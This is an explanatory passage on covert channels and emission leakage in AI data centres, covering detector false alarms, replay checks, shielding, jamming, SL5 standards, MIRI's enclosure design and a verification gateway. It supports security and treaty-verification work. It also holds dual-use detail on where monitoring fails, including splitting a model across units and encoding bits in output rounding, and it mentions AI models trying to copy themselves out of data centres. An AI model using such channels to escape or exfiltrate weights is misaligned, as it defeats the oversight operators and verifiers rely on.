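A false-alarm rate below 2% can still be too high if covert channels are rare. *Protocol-independent Detection of "Messaging Ordering" Network Covert Channels* (2021) describes a detector for messages hidden in the order of network packets. Its false-alarm rate was 4.93% for a mixture of channels and as low as 0.259% for easier-to-detect kinds. Suppose it examines a million honest samples and 100 covert ones, and detects all 100 covert ones. At the lower rate, it also raises 2,590 false alarms, so an analyst has to investigate about 26 innocent cases for each real one, compared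 with 493 at the higher rate.

*Cross-Router Covert Channels* (2019) explains that a detector also needs a profile of harmless activity. A sender may be able to imitate that profile. Chen, Moore and colleagues (2014) tested this in *Detecting Covert Timing Channels with Time-Deterministic Replay*, using a file server that hid messages in the gaps between its network packets. They compared four statistical tests with their own method, which replays the server's work.

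The table gives the probability that each method rates a randomly chosen trace with a message as more suspicious than a randomly chosen trace without one. Guessing would score 0.5.

| Method | Simple channel | Reuses honest gaps | Imitates honest statistics | Rarely transmits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average and spread of the gaps | 1.00 | 0.46 | 0.22 | 0.75 |
| Full distribution of the gaps | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.41 | 0.81 |
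| Regularity over time | 1.00 | 0.73 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Repeated patterns | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.64 |
| Replay | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

All the tests detected the simple channel, but none of the four statistical tests reliably detected the sender that rarely transmitted. The regularity test also tends to raise many false alarms when honest traffic varies a lot.

Chen and colleagues recorded everything the server received, then replayed the same inputs on a trusted copy of its software and compared the timing of the packets. The replay reproduced the original timing to within 1.85%, so larger differences suggested that someone had altered the software.

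A sender could hide a message in the remaining 1.85%, about 0.14 milliseconds for a typical gap. The researchers consider this impractical because the network itself typically added 0.18 milliseconds of random delay. Random delay of that size would slow the message, but an error-correcting code could still get it through. The argument is weaker for emissions, because an antenna next to the machine avoids the network's delays.

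### Fault or cheating

Even if a monitor detects every mismatch, the verifier must still determine whether the operator cheated, a cosmic ray flipped a bit or the checking software misjudged an unusual case. Cankaya calls this the attribution problem in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a MIRI working paper.

A covert adversary has less reason to fear detection if the verifier readily accepts malfunction as an explanation, but if the verifier treats every bug as a violation, false accusations will soon destroy the agreement. Cankaya cites the overconfident intelligence about Iraq's weapons of mass destruction as a warning against escalating on ambiguous evidence.

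Cankaya proposes testing the system beforehand to learn what its typical false alarms look like. The two sides would also agree on a series of increasingly intrusive investigations that must end in a finding of either technical error or malice. Cankaya does not specify what these investigations would involve, partly because that is a political question. Kimpson similarly compares his alarms to anomalies in nuclear inspections, which prompt an inquiry but do not establish a violation.

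An operator can also use faults to send the message. Cankaya and colleagues describe a machine that fails to answer certain requests while its operator blames the hardware or software. Each failure may look genuine, because the information lies in which requests fail. Faults in the auditing equipment could leak the operator's secrets to the verifier in the same way, one bit at a time. Cankaya and colleagues suggest that both sides agree on how many such faults to tolerate before they investigate. This limits the leak without anyone deciding whether a particular fault was deliberate.

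### Evidence of intent

A verifier who suspects signalling can get the baseline that the test of arrangement needs by running the same work on a known-good machine of the same design and comparing the emissions. A difference shows that something about the suspect machine is unusual, but the cause might be a worn part or a different temperature rather than signalling. Kimpson's results show how much one GPU can vary. A model fitted to about four minutes of inference flagged 11% of the rest of the same run and 29% of inference recorded on other days. The comparison also fails if both machines come from a factory that builds the same Trojan into every chip.

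Another check is to replay the declared computation. In Cankaya's design, the verifier receives cryptographic fingerprints of the data centre's network traffic, which prevent the operator from changing the records later. The verifier then picks random samples, and trusted computers inside the data centre repeat the calculations exactly. To do this, they need the model's weights, the type of hardware, the software versions, how the work was divided among chips and the number of requests processed together.

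If the replay gives a different answer, the records were false, something malfunctioned, or the machine did different work from what the operator claimed. If the answer matches, the declared computation produces the declared output, but the machine may not have done the work at the normal time, so this check would miss a message encoded in the timing of honest jobs. Chen and colleagues' replay would be better suited to finding such a message, but their prototype ran Java programs on a single processor core, whose timing is far simpler to reproduce than a GPU cluster's.

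Code review can give more direct evidence of intent. A program that reads a password file and then varies the GPU's load according to the file's contents is hard to explain as a fault. In *ODINI*, Guri's laboratory noted that the signalling code needs only simple instructions and no special privileges, so it may look harmless by itself. The reviewer has to find the connection between the secret and the load, and know that the machine ran the code that was reviewed.

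Taking the hardware apart can show that a signal is deliberate if it reveals a part with no legitimate purpose, as it did with the embassy typewriters. Finding no such part is much weaker evidence that the leakage is accidental. Cankaya doubts that inspectors can rule out Trojans in advanced chips, citing doping changes like Becker's. The design therefore has both sides inspect only simple components, such as splitters made of fused glass fibres, which they could remove and take to a laboratory at short notice.

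Evidence of a deliberate covert channel may not show who built it. Malware planted by an intruder and software installed by the operator could contain the same signalling code. To tell the two cases apart, investigators would need evidence from outside the signal, such as access records.

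## Threat models and defences for compromised compute

Defenders usually must choose their protection before they know whether anyone is signalling. The right choice depends on who or what they cannot trust: people outside the building, the software, the manufacturer or the machine's owner.

### Four situations

In the simplest situation, a company runs its own model on hardware that works as designed, and an outsider records the hardware's emissions. The company holds the secrets, such as the weights and its customers' data, and no one is deliberately transmitting them. The defence fails if the outsider collects enough traces to learn something useful. A few leaked bits seldom matter, because a few bits of a model's weights are useless by themselves.

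Malware on the same hardware can deliberately send data through a side channel. The defence then fails as soon as one short message, such as a 512-bit key, gets out.

The company may also receive hardware that someone altered before delivery. An implant can transmit even if none of the software is malicious, and reinstalling the software does not remove it. Under the test of arrangement, whoever altered the hardware counts as a sender, even if the message comes from the company's own work.

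In the last situation, the owner is the adversary. Suppose a government has agreed to limit how it uses AI and lets a foreign verifier check its data centres. The owner already knows every secret on the machines, but wants to hide undeclared work, which may mean smuggling a model in or results out. The verifier can tolerate a few leaked bits, but it fails if the owner benefits from undeclared work with little risk of being caught.

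The verifier's own equipment creates the opposite risk. Cankaya assumes that the verifier wants to steal the prover's weights, code and training data, so the prover has to treat the verifier's devices as possible senders of covert signals.

| Situation | Who holds the secret | Sender | What counts as failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| An outsider listens to an honest machine | The owner | None | The outsider learns something useful |
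| Malware on honest hardware | The owner, and malware that can read it | The malware | One valuable message gets out |
| Hardware altered before delivery | The owner | The implant | One valuable message gets out |
| An owner whom a verifier must check | The owner | The owner | Undeclared work pays off undetected |
| The verifier's devices in the owner's building | The owner | The verifier's devices | Any secret reaches the verifier |

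A defender may face several of these threats at once. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* groups emission attacks with wiretaps and digital access to air-gapped networks, and also lists deliberate compromise of the machine-learning supply chain. An attacker capable of one of these may be capable of the others.

### Defences that need the machine's cooperation

Masking and shuffling work only if the machine carries them out. Malware would run its own unmasked program, and an owner signalling to himself has no reason to mask anything. An implant that leaks the masks, like Becker's, defeats masking from inside the chip.

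Masking may still help against malware that doesn't yet have the secret. If the malware first has to collect a key through a side channel, as BitJabber's might, masking can block that step, so the malware has nothing valuable to send over its fast channel. Masking does not help if the malware can read the key directly from memory.

### Weakening the signal

IEEE's *Tempest / Data Security* divides the countermeasures to compromising emissions into shielding, filtering and distance. Jamming adds noise instead of weakening the signal. All four act between the chip and the receiver, so they lower the signal-to-noise ratio whether the leakage is accidental or deliberate.

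The same shielding can nevertheless stop an eavesdropper but barely hinder a sender. Suppose it cuts the signal's power at the receiver 100-fold (20 decibels), and most of the noise comes from the receiver. An eavesdropper who recovers weights by correlation would then need about 100 times as many traces, or 200 million instead of the 2 million that Horvath and colleagues used at one metre. A sender whose channel had a capacity of 100,000 bits per second would still have at least 1,000 bits per second, enough to send Millen's key in about half a second.

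To stretch that half-second to a year, the shielding would have to cut the original signal by at least 98 decibels. This is possible, since some enclosures built to an NSA specification achieve about 100 decibels between 100 MHz and 10 GHz, according to MIRI.

An AI rack is harder to enclose than an office computer because it needs openings for large flows of air, thick power cables and many optical fibres. MIRI calculates that at the frequency of BitJabber's signal, each 7 micrometres of steel absorbs about 9 decibels, so a sheet one millimetre thick would absorb more than 1,200. Nearly all the signal that escapes will therefore come through the openings, so MIRI suggests running cables, pipes and air through conduits with at least two right-angled bends.

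Separation can also mean keeping cables apart. The Aerospace Corporation's *PE-19(1)*, a set of requirements for spacecraft, covers the distance between "red" cables, which carry unencrypted secrets, and "black" cables, which do not. It also covers filters on the red power lines. Without such measures, a secret signal on one cable can induce a faint copy on another that leaves the protected area.

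### Finding added transmitters

Inspection works against a sender who needs a part with no legitimate purpose, such as an ultrasonic transducer or a hidden optical fibre, but not against software that signals with unmodified parts. MIRI suggests that a verifier with little time start with channels that are fast even without hidden hardware, mainly radio from unmodified parts and signals on power lines.

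A verifier cannot take every rack apart, so MIRI proposes random samples. If a fraction p of the racks contains hidden transmitters and inspectors check n racks, the probability of finding at least one is

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

The formula assumes that an inspector never misses a transmitter. If one rack in ten is altered, checking ten racks finds a transmitter 65% of the time. If one in a hundred is altered, the figure drops to about 10%, and inspectors would have to check 299 racks to raise it to 95%. MIRI assumes that a rack costs $4 million, so destroying ten would cost $40 million and destroying 299 would cost about $1.2 billion.

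Inspectors can save money by destroying only the components most likely to hide something. They can also X-ray parts and compare them with a known-good design, or open servers and put them back into service. But each of these cheaper methods is more likely to miss a well-hidden implant.

A low chance of detection may still deter a covert adversary. Cankaya, following earlier work by Aumann and Lindell, treats cheating as deterred when the probability of detection multiplied by the loss from being caught exceeds the expected gain. With a 10% chance of detection, that loss must be more than ten times the expected gain. Cankaya also warns that an adversary can practise in secret on a replica of the defences and then use only the attacks that worked reliably.

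### Emissions and covert channels in security standards

US government agencies and many companies choose their security measures from NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (SP 800-53). It has one control for emissions, PE-19, and another for covert channels, SC-31.

NIST did not divide PE-19 and SC-31 by intent, although their names suggest that PE-19 deals with accidental leakage and SC-31 with deliberate signalling. PE-19 requires organisations to protect a system from leakage through electromagnetic emissions, and Open Security Architecture's *PE-19 Information Leakage*, which reproduces the control, says the release of data can be "intentional or unintentional". CSF Tools' *SC-31* says an organisation must look for communications within the system that could serve as covert storage or timing channels, and estimate their maximum bandwidth.

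Malware that signals by radio uses a covert channel that falls most naturally under PE-19, whose basic wording does not require anyone to estimate the channel's rate. Sound and heat fit poorly under both PE-19, which covers only electromagnetic emissions, and SC-31, which concerns communications within the system, so an organisation could apply both controls without ever considering fan noise.

SC-31 has optional additions that suit AI hardware. In one, an organisation reduces a channel's maximum bandwidth to a value it chooses, and in another it measures the bandwidth of a system's channels in the environment where it operates. According to the guidance in *SC-31 Covert Channel Analysis*, covert channels usually cannot be eliminated completely without a large loss of performance.

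The guidance also describes developers as best placed to find likely covert channels. That makes sense for malware on trustworthy hardware. If the developer may have built the channel, as with a hardware Trojan or an owner under inspection, someone else has to do the analysis.

These controls are not always mandatory. Tarleton State University's *PE-19* makes the emissions control discretionary, which is reasonable for a university with few secrets of interest to an eavesdropper.

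### Security Level 5

The companies that build the most advanced models have much more to protect. RAND, a US research organisation, introduced a scale of security levels in its 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights*. A system at the highest level, Security Level 5, could plausibly withstand top-priority operations by the world's most capable state attackers. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) turns this level into requirements.

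The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* adapts NIST's catalogue to AI data centres through 43 controls, with a target date of 2028 or 2029. Its first version focuses on measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings and hardware purchases. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, the group behind the standard wants US laboratories to be able to switch to SL5 within three to six months of deciding to.

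The standard addresses emissions by requiring facilities to be built to part of ICD 705, the US intelligence community's rules for rooms that hold secret information. These rules cover acoustic protection and shielding against electromagnetic emissions. Which part applies depends on whether the main concern is theft of weights and keys or also includes sabotage and theft of algorithms.

Inside the facility, weights sit in isolated enclaves on a network with no outside connections. Hardware limits how fast data can leave an enclave, to prevent theft of the weights even if every other measure fails. At 25,000 bits per second, for example, stealing a trillion 8-bit weights would take about ten years. The limit applies to data that malware sends over the wires, but a radio signal would bypass it, so the enclave still needs shielding. MIRI notes that the standard also requires X-rays, material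 analysis and electrical tests of components to detect hardware altered before delivery.

The standard's threat model classes AI models that try to copy themselves out of the data centre as a kind of insider threat. The current version has no measures specific to them, but a model that can run programs on its own machine could signal in the same way as malware, and many of the same defences would apply.

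These requirements cover an eavesdropper, malware and a dishonest supplier, but not a dishonest owner, because the owner carries them out.

### Limiting an owner who may cheat

Verification needs safeguards that the hardware's owner cannot secretly bypass. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper, describes six ways to check compliance with an agreement. Three are technical: security features in the chips, devices that intercept network traffic, and sensors that measure things such as power draw. The others rely on whistleblowers, national intelligence agencies and interviews with staff. Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around the technical methods until research makes substantial progress.

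Intercepting traffic is useful only if nearly all the data passes through the monitored links. MIRI does not try to reduce the rate of every other path to zero. It tolerates a few kilobits per second, on the ground that a covert adversary could do little with them. At 5,000 bits per second, sending a model with 70 billion 8-bit weights takes

70 × 10⁹ × 8 / 5,000 = 1.12 × 10⁸ seconds

or about 3.5 years. Separate groups of machines that train one model together normally exchange an update for every weight after every step. At this rate, even if they compressed the updates a thousandfold, each exchange would take more than a day.

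MIRI's example design encloses eight racks at a time. The table gives its main defences.

| Path | Defence |
|---|---|
| Radio | Metal around the unit and between racks, jammers, antennas that listen for signals |
| Power cables | Filters, with added noise at the frequencies the filters let through |
| Optical fibre | Converters that turn light into an electrical signal and back, or sensors with secret capabilities |
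| Sound in air | The metal enclosure, jamming and listening |
| Sound in solids | Air between racks and vibration isolation beneath them |
| Cooling water | A grounded, transparent tank in which the water falls through air |
| Tunnels under the floor | A tempered glass plate beneath each rack that shatters if someone drills into it |

Jamming could help a sender hide, because the noise also interferes with the verifier's sensors. MIRI proposes two solutions. The jammer can pause at moments the sender cannot predict, so that the sensors can detect any transmission in progress. Alternatively, the verifier can give the sensors the exact jamming signal, which they subtract from what they receive. Ordinary radios have reduced jamming by 39 decibels in this way.

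Keeping a 1 GHz band below about 1,000 bits per second requires an SNR of −62 decibels. MIRI writes the limit on the SNR as

SNR ≤ P × a / J

where P is the strongest signal that a sender can produce without detection, a is the fraction of it that gets through the shielding, and J is the jamming power. If the shielding removes 40 decibels, the jamming has to be 22 decibels stronger than the sender's signal, or about 160 times as powerful.

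This works for a receiver in a neighbouring rack, because the metal between the racks weakens the signal but not the jammer aimed at the receiver. It does not work for a receiver outside the enclosure, because MIRI's jammers are inside and the walls weaken the jamming as much as the signal, leaving their ratio unchanged. The shielding then helps only by pushing the signal below the ordinary noise outside. The 40 and 22 decibels therefore do not add up to 62, and either the jamming or the shielding has to provide almost the whole reduction by itself.

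Power cables are also hard to secure because commercial filters leave a band of several kilohertz open. MIRI expects added noise to reduce each cable to tens of bits per second. At 30 bits per second each, a unit's 64 cables would carry 1,920 bits per second, a large share of the few kilobits per second that can be tolerated.

MIRI applies the tolerance to individual racks or units, but an operator could copy a model to 100 units and have each send a different hundredth of it. At 5,000 bits per second each, they would send the 70-billion-weight model in 13 days instead of 3.5 years. The tolerance has to be defined for the combined output of all units that can reach a common receiver, unless the building's walls stop their combined signal.

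### Cost and readiness

MIRI estimates that the parts would cost $35,000 to $150,000 per eight-rack unit, or about 0.1–0.5% of the racks' price. Power filters probably account for most of the cost, and the range is wide because manufacturers now make these filters largely by hand and to order. The estimate excludes guards and inspections. One destructive inspection of ten racks would ruin $40 million of hardware, which is enough to pay for the parts to protect at least 260 units.

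Large training runs would also cost more to monitor than inference because they send far more data between units. MIRI estimates that the optical converters for the most demanding case would cost a single-digit percentage of the servers' cost, well above the general estimate.

The proposal is based on three weeks of research, and nobody has built a prototype. MIRI recommends building one and letting specialists attack it before states rely on the design. Cankaya lists power filters, enclosures suitable for mass production and the jamming scheme among the open problems. The few-kilobit limit remains a design target until someone measures how much signal escapes from a working unit.

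The room where the verifier's computers check samples of the prover's data needs much stricter protection. These computers handle weights and customer data, and Cankaya thinks leaking even a few bits could be serious. The room may hold only three racks, so it is practical to guard it far more heavily than a whole data centre.

### The gateway on the wired links

Even perfect shielding would leave the cables that carry the data centre's permitted traffic. In June 2026, Cankaya and colleagues proposed a gateway for these links. Data leaving the building goes through three stages:

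1. The gateway overwrites parts of each packet's header that a sender could choose freely, such as connection numbers and padding.
2. It holds the packets briefly and sends them out on a fixed schedule, as a fresh optical signal. This removes most messages hidden in the timing and any hidden in the properties of the original light.
3. It calculates the cryptographic fingerprints that let the verifier check samples of the data later.

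Some header fields must be unpredictable for security reasons, but whoever chooses their values could hide a message in them. The prover's and verifier's devices therefore each commit to a number before either reveals it, and the gateway combines the two. Neither side can control the result as long as the other's number is random.

The prover also has to be sure that the gateway sends the verifier only fingerprints. A simple glass splitter gives the prover a copy of everything on that link, and the prover checks the fingerprints by recalculating them. Neither side has to trust a chip made by the other.

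Some capacity for covert signalling remains because replaying a model on different hardware can produce slightly different rounding errors, so the verifier has to accept small deviations in the output. A dishonest prover could send a message by choosing among the acceptable outputs. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that this channel could carry about 0.1 bits per token. For 200,000 GPUs that each produce 2,000 tokens per second, that adds up to about 40 million bits per second.

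That figure is a worst case, which assumes that every GPU is busy and the prover controls every output. It is still 8,000 times the 5,000 bits per second in MIRI's example. A cheating operator would have little reason to signal through the cooling water while this path stayed open. Exact replay would close it, and Cankaya reports reproducing the rounding exactly for a model with 4 billion weights. Verifiers would have to do the same for much larger models, spread across many chips.

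The prover could also leak information by faking hardware failures. A cluster of this size would normally have about 96 failures a day, and the point at which each failure cuts off an answer can carry about 13 bits, for a total of roughly 1,000 bits a day. If the prover also chose which answers to interrupt, the same assumptions would allow about 3,800 bits a day.

The gateway does not limit messages hidden in data that enters the building, such as users' prompts, so the 3.5-year calculation does not show that a prover would need years to smuggle in an undeclared model.

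Cankaya and colleagues have not built the device either, but they expect that a small team of engineers would need a few months to do so. Their software simulation handled about 39 million bits per second, while a typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100 billion. However, other researchers have built hardware that cleans packet headers at the speed of such a link.

### What a low rate still exposes

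The table gives the time to send different amounts of data at the three rates above, without allowing for errors.

| Content | Faked failures, 1,000 bits per day | MIRI's example, 5,000 bits per second | Model outputs, 40 million bits per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Millen's 512-bit key | 12 hours | 0.1 seconds | 13 microseconds |
| A page of 3,000 characters | 24 days | 5 seconds | 0.6 milliseconds |
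| Ten million 16-bit LoRA weights | 438 years | 9 hours | 4 seconds |
| A model with 70 billion 8-bit weights | 1.5 million years | 3.5 years | 4 hours |

A limit of a few kilobits per second protects a large model but not a key, a password, a short report or the model's answers. A token from a vocabulary of about 150,000 takes at most about 17 bits, so 5,000 bits per second could carry about 290 tokens per second, or 25 million a day.

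This matters because Cankaya regards using an approved model for a forbidden purpose as the hardest violation to detect. The model is already in the data centre, so the operator has to move only questions and answers. Small LoRA updates could also change the model's behaviour, and at this rate ten million LoRA weights would arrive overnight.

Cankaya and colleagues recognise the danger of hidden computation that sends out only brief results. They propose accounting for how the chips spend their time, so that the operator cannot do undeclared work. The rate limit supports this accounting but cannot replace it.

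### Should a defender ignore intent?

For a small, very sensitive room, defenders should prepare for the worst-case sender without asking whether a leak is deliberate. A channel's capacity limits both leakage and signalling, at least when the sender can do everything the victim does. PE-19 already treats intentional and unintentional emissions alike, and a metal wall works the same way against both.

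Defending against the worst case may cost far more than the threat justifies. A company worried only about a distant eavesdropper may need just some shielding and a locked door. Protecting against a hostile owner also requires filters on every cable, guards, and regular dismantling of expensive hardware. NATO, for example, spent heavily on shielding during the Cold War to stop an attacker who never came.

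A barrier's reliability also depends on who maintains it, because a dishonest operator could drill a hole in it. An honest company can maintain its own enclosure, but in a verified data centre the verifier has to supply or inspect the barrier, and the prover checks that the verifier's equipment doesn't itself leak secrets.

The right response to a leak also depends on its cause. For accidental leakage, engineers can add shielding or change the computation. If malware is signalling, the owner also has to isolate the machine, replace every key and password the malware could read, and look for the receiver. If the hardware contains a Trojan, the owner has to replace the hardware and check everything else from the same supplier. If the owner of a verified data centre may be responsible, the verifier first has to rule out a fault.

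No single worst case covers all four situations. The few kilobits per second that MIRI would allow a hostile owner would be disastrous for a company trying to keep a key from malware. But if an AI agreement required every data centre to meet the standard the company needs for its key, the cost could prevent the agreement from being signed.

Suppressing every emission can make verification harder. Gargiulo and Kulp used a GPU's supply current to recognise training, and a filter between the GPU and the probe could remove the pattern they relied on. A verifier who wants to use this leakage has to put the probe between the GPU and the filter, and the prover then has to keep the probe's readings from leaving the building.
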